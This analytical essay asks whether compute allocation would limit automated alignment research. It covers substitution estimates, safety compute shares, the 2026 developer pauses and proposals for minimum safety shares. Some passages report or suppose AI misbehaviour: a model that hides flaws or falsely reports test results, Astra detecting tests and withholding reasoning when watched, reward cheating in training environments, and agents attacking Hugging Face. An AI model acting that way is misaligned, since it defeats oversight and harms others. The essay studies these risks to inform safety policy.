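The two results differ because the price of compute fell while the price of a frontier experiment rose. Over the period, developers spent a larger share of their research money on compute. If they were buying computing power, which was getting cheaper, this is what one would expect if compute and researchers are substitutes. But if they were buying frontier experiments, whose price was rising faster than wages, they presumably spent more because they couldn't do without them.

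The data are weak, especially for research compute. Whitfill and Wu had one press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training in 2024, and they applied that ratio to every developer in every year. Both estimates depend only on how the inputs changed over time, so they could be wrong if the true ratio changed, but not if it was merely different. The frontier version is more vulnerable because a fixed ratio keeps the number of frontier experiments constant in the data, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge. The 2024 figure is also uncertain. Epoch AI later estimated that 90 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute that year went to experiments and only 10 percent to final training runs, although it may have drawn the line between them differently.

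Whitfill and Wu's headcounts also include sales and operations staff, and they filled gaps in the wage data from job postings and salary websites. DeepMind's accounts are the best source on wages, and the estimates for DeepMind alone are close to the main results, at 2.30 for the compute version and −0.01 for the frontier version. Using only the years from 2020 gives 1.49 for the compute version, with a standard error of 0.67, so a value below 1 is quite possible. Calculating the price of compute differently gives 0.89. Whitfill and Wu describe these results as qualitatively similar, which seems too generous when the main compute estimate is above 1 and this one is below it. At 0.89, a hundredfold increase in labour would raise output about sevenfold instead of 35-fold, and there would be a ceiling on output, though a distant one. The frontier version is more stable and stays at or below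 0.13 in every check.

They don't choose between the versions. The compute version has better data, but if it described research correctly, accounting for the size of training runs shouldn't have changed the answer so much. The estimates range from no gain to a 35-fold gain, which is little help in deciding how much compute to give a team of agents.

### Work since then

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, considered σ = 1 as a baseline case and estimated the weight on compute. In a competitive market, an input's weight equals its share of spending, and they guessed that compute takes 59 to 75 percent of research spending at a frontier developer. With two thirds of the weight on compute, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only 4.6-fold, compared with tenfold in the table. The equal weights in the worked example may therefore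 overstate how much adding agents would raise output.

Ho and Whitfill asked whether AI systems could improve AI software faster and faster without more chips, which they call a software intelligence explosion. This requires that doubling research input more than doubles software efficiency. Several of their central estimates met this condition when they ignored compute. When they accounted for fixed compute at σ = 1, the estimates fell by a factor of three and none met it. They stress that the data behind these estimates are poor.

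A year later, the leading review of the subject still had no better estimate. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) surveyed the existing evidence on each part of the feedback from AI systems to AI research. On how well labour can replace experiment compute, they listed only Whitfill and Wu's study and called its findings inconclusive. Whitfill and Wu both co-wrote the review, so this assessment is unlikely to be biased against their study.

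Cunningham and colleagues try to avoid the problem by asking how much research effort rises when models improve, whatever the bottlenecks are. They measure models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. They roughly calculate that progress would speed itself up without any growth in staff or compute if each extra point on the index raised research effort by at least 15 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and over roughly that period Anthropic's staff went from no clear benefit to reporting that Claude made them four times as productive. That works out to a gain of about 9 percent per point, compounded, which is the estimate Cunningham and colleagues use. They think the staff very likely overestimated, which would make the true gain smaller, but they also think it has been growing.

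We can't use this calculation to predict what would happen to a team with very many agents and few chips, because developers were adding compute quickly during those 16 points and people were still doing much of the work. If σ is low, the gain from each further point will shrink as agents take over and experiments become the scarce input.

OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. A developer wouldn't shift compute so sharply from experiments to coding agents if extra labour no longer helped it. But the share started from a low base, so the growth may show only that OpenAI had been short of labour until then.

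In a note published by METR (2026), Whitfill and Cunningham wrote that they didn't find the evidence overwhelming for any of the possible bottlenecks, including experiments, and couldn't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) leaves experiment compute out of its model, though it acknowledges that this compute could be a strong complement to research labour. The model does use an elasticity of substitution below 1, but that value is assumed, not estimated, and applies between different research tasks, so it shouldn't count as further evidence that compute is a bottleneck.

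### Getting more from each chip

Tom Davidson makes the best-developed case against a compute bottleneck in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). He responds to an argument that takes its value for σ, the elasticity of substitution, from the rest of the economy. A study of American manufacturing put σ at about 0.7, and at that value even unlimited AI labour could make software progress only about six times faster. The economic estimates Davidson had heard of range from 0.45 to 0.87, which would limit the speed-up to between about 2 and about 100 times. He thinks σ for AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1.

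One of his reasons is that economists usually estimate σ from data in which the ratio of labour to capital has only varied about twofold. In the worked example, doubling L raises output by 33 percent if σ is 0.5, by 41 percent if it is 1 and by 46 percent if it is 2. An error of a few percent in measuring output would hide the difference. But increasing L a hundredfold multiplies output by 2, 10 and 30 for the same three values. The objection applies equally to optimistic and pessimistic estimates.

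Davidson also points out that estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, perhaps because companies need time to reorganise around an input that has become plentiful. A factory might take years to do this, but fast-thinking AI researchers could do it in days or weeks. And economic estimates count workers without allowing for smarter ones. Davidson cites a survey in which eight AI researchers guessed how much faster progress would be if everyone in a laboratory were as good as its best employee instead of its median one. Their median answer was six times. (Eight people's guesses are thin evidence, but it is hard to believe that the answer is close to one.)

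His most practical reason is that researchers need experiments, and chips matter only for running them. Good researchers could design more informative experiments, run them on smaller models, stop the hopeless ones early and write code that wastes less chip time. If they got twice as many useful experiments from the same chips, C in the formula would effectively be 2, and any ceiling would double.

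*TasteVal* (2026) describes a test of part of this skill. An AI system decides which experiments to run and interprets the results, while a separate coding agent does the programming. The system has up to 120 hours to reach the best score it can, but only 40 chip-hours on a single H100, worth about $80 at the $2 an hour used earlier. Because it has three times as many hours as chip-hours, it has time to think before using the chip. A test like this can show whether one system uses scarce compute better than another system or a human expert, but the budget is too small to show whether that advantage would hold on frontier models.

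Small experiments help only if their results hold for large models, and a sceptic can reply that only near-frontier experiments matter. More efficient software doesn't let developers run more of those, because they use the same efficiency to train a stronger frontier model. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI compute, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world could run fell each year for a decade. Yet algorithmic progress, he says, didn't slow. This is strong evidence against a σ near zero, at least if the improvement was real.

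Some of the gain in algorithmic efficiency may have been a side effect of larger training runs. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of the measured gain might come from a handful of innovations that help more at larger scales. One study that Cunningham and colleagues cite found that algorithms for the first stage of training improved about 1.5-fold a year at small scale and 2.5-fold at the frontier. If so, a developer that stopped adding compute would also lose some of the progress that people now credit to better algorithms. Josephson, in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, treats whether the key improvements carry over from small models to large ones as a crux of the debate.

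Davidson gives a 10 to 40 percent chance that, despite compute bottlenecks, a single year of software improvements will at some point be worth a 100,000-fold increase in training compute, and he accepts that there may be a hard ceiling. Even if he is right about σ, compute would still matter a great deal to a team of agents. For σ between 0.83 and 1 in the worked example, a hundredfold increase in labour raises output only six- to tenfold, and adding a fourfold increase in compute multiplies it by another 2 to 2.6.

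### What carries over to alignment research

These estimates all concern either capability research or a developer's research as a whole. Whitfill and Wu's headcounts cover entire companies. If safety takes about 6 percent of research compute, as Anthropic estimated for a week in July, σ could be very different for safety research without noticeably affecting the company's overall ratio of compute to staff.

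Their method would also be hard to apply to a safety team, even with good internal data, because it assumes that the employer buys as much compute as it can profitably use. On a team like Superalignment, whose managers reportedly kept refusing it extra compute, the ratio of chips to people reflects what the managers were willing to give, which may be far from what the work needed.

There is good reason to think that alignment ideas often need less compute than capability ideas. Many alignment methods need little or no new training, and the compute needed to test them grows more slowly than the compute needed to train a model from scratch. Suppose a developer doubles both the size of its model and the amount of training data, so that the training run takes four times the compute. An experiment that retrains the model from scratch also takes four times the compute, but running the model on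 a fixed set of test questions takes only about twice as much. If a safety team's compute also grew fourfold, the team could run as many retraining experiments as before and about twice as many tests. The frontier version of Whitfill and Wu's formula, in which the compute for every experiment grows in step with the training run, therefore overstates how much compute this kind of work needs.

Alignment is also a smaller field than capability research, so there may be more good ideas that nobody has had time to think through. A team of agents could make a lot of progress by reading, arguing and working out which experiments are worth running.

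Other alignment work probably needs more compute per idea. Whitfill and Wu use a number x to measure how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If an experiment with a thousandth of the frontier compute is as informative as a full-sized one, x is 1,000. In capability research, x is often high because a model's error in predicting text falls fairly smoothly as models grow. In research on failures that only highly capable models show, x could be close to 1.

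Alignment researchers may also need to rule out rare failures, whereas a method that makes models stronger can be useful if it helps on average. To be 95 percent confident that a model sabotages its work less than once in 10,000 tasks, researchers would have to observe about 30,000 tasks without an incident. More AI researchers can design better tasks, but running the model on them still takes compute. Much of this testing has to be repeated for each new model.

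One of Davidson's replies applies especially poorly to alignment. He argues that developers have several routes to stronger AI, such as better experiments, data or tools around the model, and need only one of them to get past the bottleneck. This may well be true of capability, but a developer can't simply choose the route to alignment that needs the least compute if a dangerous failure shows up only in the tests that need the most. A hundred agents could solve every problem that can be solved by reading and by experimenting on small models, and the developer would still not know whether its strongest model was safe.

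Running a hundred times as many agents also might not raise L a hundredfold, because some of their work may contain errors that nobody notices. If so, human judgement would be the scarce input, and the formula has no separate term for it. More compute might not help much then either, except by allowing more experimental checks.

My best guess is that σ is well above 1 for theory and for many small-model studies, and well below 1 for confirming that a method works on a frontier model. An average for alignment research would depend on the mix of work, which would shift toward compute-heavy questions as agents finished the ones that need little compute.

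### How developers could measure it

Cunningham and colleagues suggest that developers give research teams random amounts of labour and experiment compute and compare what the teams achieve. They admit that this would be expensive, and suggest a cheaper version that uses AI labour instead of human labour. An even cheaper option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. The survey would give some idea of how much compute matters now, but it would be of little use for estimating σ, because a manager would have to distinguish a gain of 33 percent from one of 46 percent.

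*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) proposes that companies report compute as a percentage of their spending on AI research and development, and rates this as highly feasible because companies already keep the accounts. If compute gets cheaper relative to labour, its share of spending should rise when σ, the elasticity of substitution between the two, is above 1 and fall when σ is below 1. But this measure would count the compute that runs AI agents as compute, even though the agents do work that would otherwise count as labour. The share would therefore rise as agents replaced people, whatever the value of σ, unless companies reported the agents' compute separately.

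For alignment, the experiment with AI labour looks the most promising, because a developer can vary L far more than twofold by changing the number of agents. It could give the same alignment problem to one agent and, separately, to a hundred agents, with the same total number of chips each time, then repeat the comparison with four times the chips. Chen and colleagues' studies don't make this comparison, because their runs with more chips per agent also used larger models and a harder task.

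On small models, such a test might take no more compute than the studies Anthropic has already published. It would take far more on frontier models, where the answer matters most. Ho and Whitfill similarly argue that in capability research, testing whether an innovation works at frontier scale takes enough compute for a frontier training run, which very few organisations have.

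## Whether the allocation decision would be the binding limit during rapid progress

A safety team with thousands of AI researchers and few chips might get more done only if its developer gave it more chips. This could happen just when alignment work was most urgent, while AI systems were rapidly improving their own successors. The argument that it would happen has four premises:

1. Once AI agents can do alignment research, a developer can copy them, so the number of researchers stops being a limit.
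2. How much alignment research the agents get done then depends on how much compute they have.
3. The developer has far more compute than it gives to safety research.
4. Under competitive pressure, it won't raise safety's share enough.

If all four are true, the developer's decision about how to divide its compute sets the pace of alignment research. A limit is binding if easing it, with everything else unchanged, would speed up the work. The allocation decision would therefore not be the binding limit if doubling the safety team's compute didn't produce useful results any faster, for example because people already had a backlog of the agents' findings to check.

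### Whether researchers stop being scarce

AI agents are already good at carrying out research that someone else has defined. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that Claude succeeded at 76 percent of the most open-ended coding tasks staff gave it in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, as judged by another copy of Claude.

Anthropic also tested Claude's research judgement. It collected 129 moments when a human researcher had taken a wrong turn, showed models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. The best model in November 2025 proposed a better step than the human 51 percent of the time, and the best in April 2026 did so 64 percent. Because Anthropic picked moments when the human had gone wrong, this doesn't mean that Claude has better judgement than the researchers. Anthropic thinks people are still better at choosing problems, deciding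 which results to trust and recognising dead ends.

Copying an agent doesn't fix this, since a model that overlooks a flaw in an experiment will probably overlook it in all thousand copies. Developers also still act as if skilled people are scarce. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that Anthropic had moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from the teams that train and run its models. In late November it was moving more than 100 others, including some senior technical leaders. If extra copies of Claude could have done the same jobs, Anthropic would have had little reason to take these people off other work. (Many of them may be doing security engineering, so the move is weaker evidence about alignment research.)

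So the first premise largely holds for running experiments but not yet for directing them. Where it holds, compute also becomes more important, because every copy needs chips to run on.

### Whether output would depend on compute

Estimates of how easily research labour can replace compute are inconclusive, but senior people at the developers think compute matters a great deal. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (Pachocki, 2026) that meaningful improvements in algorithms tend to go with access to compute. Anthropic says that large-scale research progress mostly depends on how many experiments a developer can run and how quickly it gets the results. Both statements are mainly about capability research, though.

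Pachocki also gives a reason specific to alignment. An aligned model has to keep the values it learned in training in situations that the training didn't include. Researchers have no satisfactory theory of when models will do this, and he thinks they are unlikely to develop one soon without help from more powerful AI. For now they have to test their methods on real models, and he considers being able to test them arguably even more important than the methods themselves. Tests on the strongest models can take a lot of compute.

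But Pachocki also says that progress on alignment has generally been closely intertwined with progress in AI as a whole. One of his examples is chain-of-thought monitoring, which means looking for signs of bad intentions in the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. This became possible only after developers built models that reason in words. If he is right, some alignment progress comes from compute that a developer would count as capability research, and the safety share matters less than the second premise suggests.

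Relying on such by-products would be risky because later capability research can undo them. Pachocki says OpenAI's evaluations indicate that the company can rely less and less on chain-of-thought monitoring, partly because newer models are much smarter even when they don't write out their reasoning.

### Other limits on automated alignment work

Besides compute, the most obvious possible limit is the time people need to check what the agents produce. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith treated this as a central problem in his 2025 essay *Can we safely automate alignment research?* He distinguished empirical research, where experiments give fairly clear feedback, from conceptual research, such as reasoning about how a much more capable system would behave. People can check experiments much as they do in other sciences, but they often disagree about which conceptual work is good. Carlsmith thought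 there was a real chance of automating alignment research safely, and hoped that automated experiments would help with the conceptual research. He later joined Anthropic to help design Claude's character (*Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, 2025).

Whether reviewers or chips would be the limit depends on the size of the experiments. The $244 million that Anthropic may have had for safety compute in one quarter would support about 5,600 agents with eight H100s each, with a fifth of the money paying for the agents' inference. If 200 people could check the work and each could keep up with ten agents, they could follow only 2,000 agents, and more compute would only add to the unchecked work. If each agent needed 100 H100s for its experiments, the same budget would support about 550 agents, with only 2 percent of it going to inference. That is fewer than three agents per person, so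 chips would be the limit. The number of reviewers and their speed are guesses, but these conclusions would hold even if either guess were fairly far off.

AI systems can do some of the checking. Anthropic now has an automated reviewer read every proposed change to its code. Anthropic tested the reviewer on past changes and found that it would have caught about a third of the bugs behind earlier incidents on its website. People had missed all of these bugs. But Anthropic could calculate the figure only because the bugs had later caused incidents. A mistaken argument that a model is safe might not cause visible trouble until it was too late to correct.

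People also have to be able to trust the agents. A misaligned AI researcher could hide a flaw it found in a safety method, or report that its successor had passed a test when it hadn't. Tests of OpenAI's Astra showed how hard this would be to rule out. According to 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own* (2026), Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they couldn't determine whether the model was safe. A developer that gave such a model more chips for alignment research would get more results that it couldn't accept without checking.

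Developers can also use compute to check AI work. They can have a different model repeat it, and Pachocki wants to train monitors that look directly at a model's internal activity. But he expects developers' confidence in their monitoring to increasingly limit general AI progress, and it would presumably limit alignment research by AI agents in the same way.

Some ideas may not come from experiments. Anthropic argues that AI rarely advances through sudden insights and that most progress comes from scaling something up, seeing what breaks and fixing it. This seems right for capability research, where a developer can see that a model improved without understanding why. But if alignment needs a theory of how values generalise, testing many variations on existing methods might not produce one. Agents could work on the theory directly, though reasoning takes few chips, so a larger share of compute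 for safety would add little.

Other steps take a certain amount of time no matter how many chips a team has. To test how a model behaves on a ten-day task, researchers can run a thousand copies of the test at once, but they still have to wait ten days. If the results lead them to change the method, they have to wait again.

Security restrictions held up research at OpenAI in the summer of 2026. According to the company's August account, after its agents attacked Hugging Face, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited way to execute code fairly quickly, then reviewed the other workloads one by one. An automated alignment researcher has to run code, so during the strictest part of the stoppage it couldn't have worked on those clusters, however many chips it had. Many Astra workloads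 were still waiting for safer environments when OpenAI published the account.

### How much compute a developer could move

Developers almost certainly have far more compute than they give to safety. In the July week that Anthropic measured, capability research used almost 16 times as much compute as safety research, so a large increase for safety would be a small loss for capability research. The table starts from Anthropic's 6 percent safety share and assumes that research compute grows fourfold a year, about as fast as OpenAI's fleet grew in 2024 and 2025. The last column shows how far capability research would be behind its original path if the new share stayed in place.

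| Safety's share of research compute | Safety compute, compared with a 6% share | Loss of capability compute | How far capability compute falls behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12% | 2 times | 6% | 17 days |
| 20% | 3.3 times | 15% | 6 weeks |
| 50% | 8.3 times | 47% | 5.5 months |

These are delays in compute, and progress might be delayed less if researchers could partly make up for the missing chips. The delays would be longer if compute grew more slowly, and twice as long if it grew only twofold.

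A developer can't always move chips to safety research immediately. Safety research on the strongest models needs secure clusters, which both companies were still building in 2026. Customers also compete for the same capacity. Siddiqui (2026), in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible*, reported that heavy use of Astra had led OpenAI to stop accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT Pro plan to keep enough capacity for existing ones. A company in that position may struggle to take chips from its customers, but it could still take them from capability research.

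### What the pauses of 2026 did with compute

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. None of the public accounts gives a figure for compute moved to safety research, and most describe stopping risky work and repairing the systems it ran on.

In August OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause in reinforcement learning and the hold on its largest planned run. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) says in its summary that the company "shifted resources towards safety". OpenAI's own account partly supports this. While the largest run was on hold, the company did smaller training runs and evaluations to see how its models behaved and collect evidence that they were aligned. It also checked more of what its models did. All of this took compute, but OpenAI didn't say how much, or whether it came from the paused runs. Evaluations that decide whether a training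 run can go ahead are also closer to routine testing than to research on aligning stronger models.

Anthropic announced on 31 August, in *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, that it had paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks over the summer. An environment is a simulated setting in which a model practises tasks. Fortune (2026) reported that both companies had named these environments as a source of the problem, because a model can learn in them to earn rewards by cheating or doing harm. Repairing an environment makes the next model safer, but it doesn't require the chips left idle during the pause.

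OpenAI paused again in the autumn. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) reports that the company said it had suspended training and evaluation of its most capable models to work on safety and security, and that this put it at a competitive disadvantage. Researchers need evaluations to find out whether a safety method works, so suspending them could also have slowed some safety research.

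On 30 November Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced that the company would start pretraining its next model in January instead of November. Pretraining is the first and usually the largest stage of training. The delay will last at least six weeks, and longer if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by then, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Amodei said no particular incident prompted it. Anthropic has used the time to build highly restricted clusters for its most sensitive models and to improve its training data and environments. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues. Mathur reports how many staff moved to safety and security work but gives no figures for chips.

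The chips could matter far more than the staff. The developer in the earlier example has 30,000 H100e on safety research and a training run that uses 200,000. If it delayed the run by six weeks and lent the 200,000 to safety research, the safety team would get as much extra compute as it normally uses in 40 weeks. But capability researchers also have experiments waiting. If they got the chips, the company might start the delayed run with better algorithms than it would have had in November and make up some of the lost time.

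The pauses are good evidence that developers will sometimes give up speed for safety, but nobody outside the companies knows how they used their chips during the pauses, so this is weak evidence that developers will move compute to safety research.

### Whether competition would keep the share low

The heads of both companies say they want to put more effort into safety. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), published in September, Amodei called for slower progress on capabilities so that risk prevention could keep up, and said developers "must make wise use of the time we gain". He believes even an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong, if developers used the time to advance alignment, as quoted in The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that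 the frontier needed pacing, and said the shift of focus to safety would have a cost but be worth it, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development* (2026).

The usual reply is that no company can act on this alone without losing ground to its rivals. 80,000 Hours argues that every week a company holds back, its rivals can release a better model and win over its customers, investors and best researchers. It also notes on its podcast that OpenAI changed its safety rules in 2025 so that it could relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

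Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day Amodei announced the company's six-week delay. One day's trading is weak evidence, especially less than two weeks after the shares were listed, but investors clearly didn't treat the delay as a disaster.

Amodei also disputes the claim about researchers. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he says that many people joined Anthropic because of some responsible practice, and that he asks them to give that reason to the companies they turned down. Almost without fail, he writes, those companies then became much more interested in the practice. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi likes this effect but suspects that some candidates name a practice because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. It is also doubtful that the effect would extend to the safety share, because most companies don't say how much compute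 they give to safety. Candidates can't compare these shares the way they can compare published policies, so competition for staff would reward a larger share only if developers published it.

Pachocki's essay shows how strong competitive pressure is, even on someone who wants to slow down. He believes no developer has solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer, and he hopes voluntary slowdowns become common. Yet he also says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because it sees no other way to remain at the frontier. He counts automated alignment research among the company's urgent priorities too. OpenAI believes that with more effort it could make its models better at mathematics research, but it prefers to work on alignment and self-improvement. He doesn't say how OpenAI divides compute between those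 two.

Past conduct mostly supports the fourth premise. The Superalignment team reportedly never got close to the compute it expected. *OpenAI's ChatGPT push triggers senior staff exits* (The Irish Times, February 2026) reported that researchers at OpenAI still had to apply to top executives for computing credits. People close to the company said that, as OpenAI concentrated on improving ChatGPT, executives often refused requests from researchers who didn't work on language models, or granted too little to test an idea properly. Most alignment research does involve language models, so these refusals may not have affected it much. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, rejected the account and said that long-term, foundational research still got most of the company's compute. That category could easily include capability research, so his statement doesn't show how much compute safety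 research received.

Later in the year OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed whether its models could cause catastrophes, and gave the work to senior staff in other teams. Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* says this happened after the attack on Hugging Face, while the company was preparing to go public. The same amount of testing may have continued under other managers, but without a dedicated safety team, nobody's main job is to argue for that work's compute.

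Anthropic has loosened commitments as well. In 2023 it promised to define its fourth safety level, ASL-4, before it reached the third. According to Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments*, it released a model under the third level in May 2025 without publishing everything it had promised about ASL-4. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that its current one did define capability thresholds for ASL-4. More recently, both companies promised outside evaluators the same access as employees, but thezvi writes that they haven't given full access because they want to protect their trade secrets. These cases don't directly concern the share of compute given to safety, but they show that developers can weaken voluntary promises when keeping them becomes inconvenient.

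By the table's crude measure, raising safety's share from 6 to 20 percent would put capability compute about six weeks behind, and Anthropic has accepted a delay of that length in pretraining its next model. Competition therefore seems to leave room for a considerably larger share, although delaying one model probably sets a developer back less than permanently reducing all capability research. If Anthropic doesn't give safety a larger share, competition won't be the only reason. Anthropic may have decided that security and better training data were more urgent, or that its safety researchers couldn't yet use so many more chips.

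A leading developer would find it much harder to give safety research a 50 percent share of its compute. Amodei says that leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so a delay of five and a half months could put the leader behind a competitor.

A company might instead plan to keep the safety share low and raise it sharply near the end. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) infers from Anthropic's behaviour that the company plans to build the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pause and use up its lead on alignment research. CA23 expects the lead to be less than a month by then. If the developer in the example gave all of its research compute to safety for a month, the safety team would get as much compute as it normally uses in almost 17 months. But it couldn't do 17 months of research in that time, because many experiments depend on the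 results of earlier ones and people would need time to check the findings.

The premise would be weaker if developers slowed down together. In the statement covered by InfoCom, Altman and Greg Brockman argue that shared safety standards would stop careful companies from losing ground. Even then, safety research might not get most of the freed compute. In a hypothetical example from Dean and Larsen, a company cuts capability research from 64 to 19 percent of its compute. The share used to serve customers rises by 32 percentage points, while the share for research that doesn't advance capabilities rises by only 7.

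### Enough compute, or as much as capability research

The claim that compute would limit alignment research can be absolute or relative. It can mean that safety researchers would have too little compute to make progress, or that capability research would have so much more compute that alignment would fall behind even if both were progressing.

For most kinds of safety work, it is already hard to defend the claim that researchers have too little compute in absolute terms. Anthropic's safety researchers may have had roughly 36,000 to 52,000 H100e in July 2026. If the company's compute grew fourfold over the next year and safety's share stayed constant, they would have 144,000 to 208,000. That would be enough for a very large number of experiments on small models and quite a few on frontier models, though it might still be too little to train a frontier model from scratch.

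Growth doesn't help in the same way with the relative claim. Suppose that models become dangerous once capability research has used another million H100e-years of compute, and that research compute is always split 94 percent to capabilities and 6 percent to safety. By then, safety research will have used about 64,000 H100e-years. If the company's fleet grew twice as fast, dangerous models would arrive sooner, but safety research would still have used about 64,000 H100e-years by that point. If safety's share were 20 percent, it would have used 250,000.

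Better algorithms make the problem worse if they help only capability research. If AI agents made capability research twice as efficient, it would reach the same point after half a million H100e-years, and safety research would have used only 32,000 by then. According to WPXI, METR examined Anthropic's internal data and estimated that the company was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought help from AI was much of the reason. Safety research may not gain as much from AI, because its results are often harder to check.

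How much the relative claim matters depends on whether researchers need to solve alignment only once. If someone found a method that worked for all later models, safety research would need only enough compute to find and confirm it before the deadline. If every stronger model brought new kinds of failure, safety researchers would have to repeat much of their work each time, on larger models and with less time between releases. Pachocki warns that progress in alignment that generalises well may not stay far enough ahead of progress in general intelligence. OpenAI's chain-of-thought monitoring became less reliable within a few years, which suggests that at least some safety methods don't last.

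### When the conclusion holds

The allocation decision would be the binding limit on research that needs large experiments and gives results that people can check quickly. Developers would also need secure clusters for the experiments, and either agents they could trust or a good way to catch untrustworthy ones. Testing whether a safety method still works on a frontier model comes closest to meeting these conditions. A team with hundreds of promising methods and only enough chips to test 17 of them in a quarter would benefit from a larger share of compute.

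Theoretical work, and small studies that agents can produce faster than people can read them, would probably run short of human attention or good ideas before compute. This could change quickly if AI systems became reliable at checking each other's work, because developers could then use far more agents. Compute might become the limit on most alignment research within a few months of such an advance, while a company that had planned its compute a year ahead would still be using its old allocation.

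A developer's compute allocation affects how much time its safety team has, even if the team can't use more chips. Less compute for capability research would delay the next model and give people longer to check results, wait for slow experiments and think. The delay would be about the same whether the freed chips went to safety researchers, served customers or stood idle.

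## Proposals for a minimum safety share

A developer that fears falling behind its rivals might accept a larger safety share if its rivals had to accept one too. Some proposals would set a share of money or compute. Another would set only the conditions under which developers should start moving resources to safety.

Gan reports that in 2024 Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other researchers called for at least a third of AI research and development budgets to go to safety and ethical use. Ethical use covers more than safety research, and a company could meet part of the target by hiring people, but it could hardly meet the whole target without using more compute. If a developer spends two thirds of its research budget on compute and gives safety 6 percent of that compute, safety gets 4 percent of the budget. To reach a third without more compute, the company would have to spend 88 percent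 of its non-compute research budget on safety. Even if it spent half of that non-compute budget on safety, it would still have to give safety a quarter of its research compute.

Two more proposals followed an open letter of July 2026, in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to support work on tools for pacing automated AI development. The first, *How to pace the US frontier*, came from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress. It suggests that the government require each developer to use at least 70 percent of its compute to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research that it publishes. That would leave at most 5 percent for capability research, including training runs and research agents. Developers could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to safety nonprofits.

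The group would introduce these limits once AI can fully automate software engineering. Its members' median forecasts for that are between 2027 and 2030. Before then, the group would pilot a minimum safety share of 5 to 20 percent. It developed these ideas in about a week and calls them tentative.

The table applies the two sets of percentages to the developer in the earlier example, which has a million H100e. The third row assumes the developer applies the one-third target to its research compute as well as the rest of its research budget.

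| Rule | Safety research (H100e) | Capability research (H100e) | Customers (H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | 30,000 | 470,000 | 500,000 |
| Safety minimum of 5 percent, taken from capability research | 50,000 | 450,000 | 500,000 |
| A third of research compute for safety | 167,000 | 333,000 | 500,000 |
| 25 percent for safety and 70 percent for customers | 250,000 | 50,000 | 700,000 |

In *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D?*, published by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, Fist, Khan and colleagues (2026) want the government to specify in advance thresholds at which automated AI research poses severe risks. A company that crossed one would have incentives to move compute and staff out of the risky work. It could use them to serve customers and build applications, or to make AI models safer and society better able to withstand them. The proposal sets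 no minimum percentage for safety.

Fist and colleagues propose that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, part of the US Department of Commerce, write guidelines on how frontier AI developers should divide resources between capability research and work on monitoring, control and alignment. The guidelines would also explain how developers could reallocate compute and researchers while staying commercially viable. Fist and colleagues don't yet ask anyone to commit to following them.

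This approach avoids choosing a number on weak evidence. But it could leave a company with a very small safety team until it crosses a threshold, when the team would suddenly have to use far more compute well. Knowing how much compute safety research gets before then would also help. Fist and colleagues want companies to publish how they divide their compute, but disclosure would be voluntary, and their example categories don't separate safety research from other research.

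### Laws and agreements without a minimum

The White House Accord sets no amount of compute for safety research, and the legislation that Amodei proposed on 30 November doesn't seem to set one either. InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026) and Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) list five measures:

- risk assessments before a company trains a model or uses it internally;
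- mandatory independent tests, with government power to block unsafe models;
- outside evaluators with access like that of employees;
- a wait of 60 to 90 days before a company uses a more capable model to improve future ones;
- limits on training or using models whose capabilities have outrun the safeguards.

The last measure could raise the safety share indirectly, because a developer would need better safeguards before it could train its next model. But the developer might improve them through security engineering or closer monitoring and do little extra alignment research.

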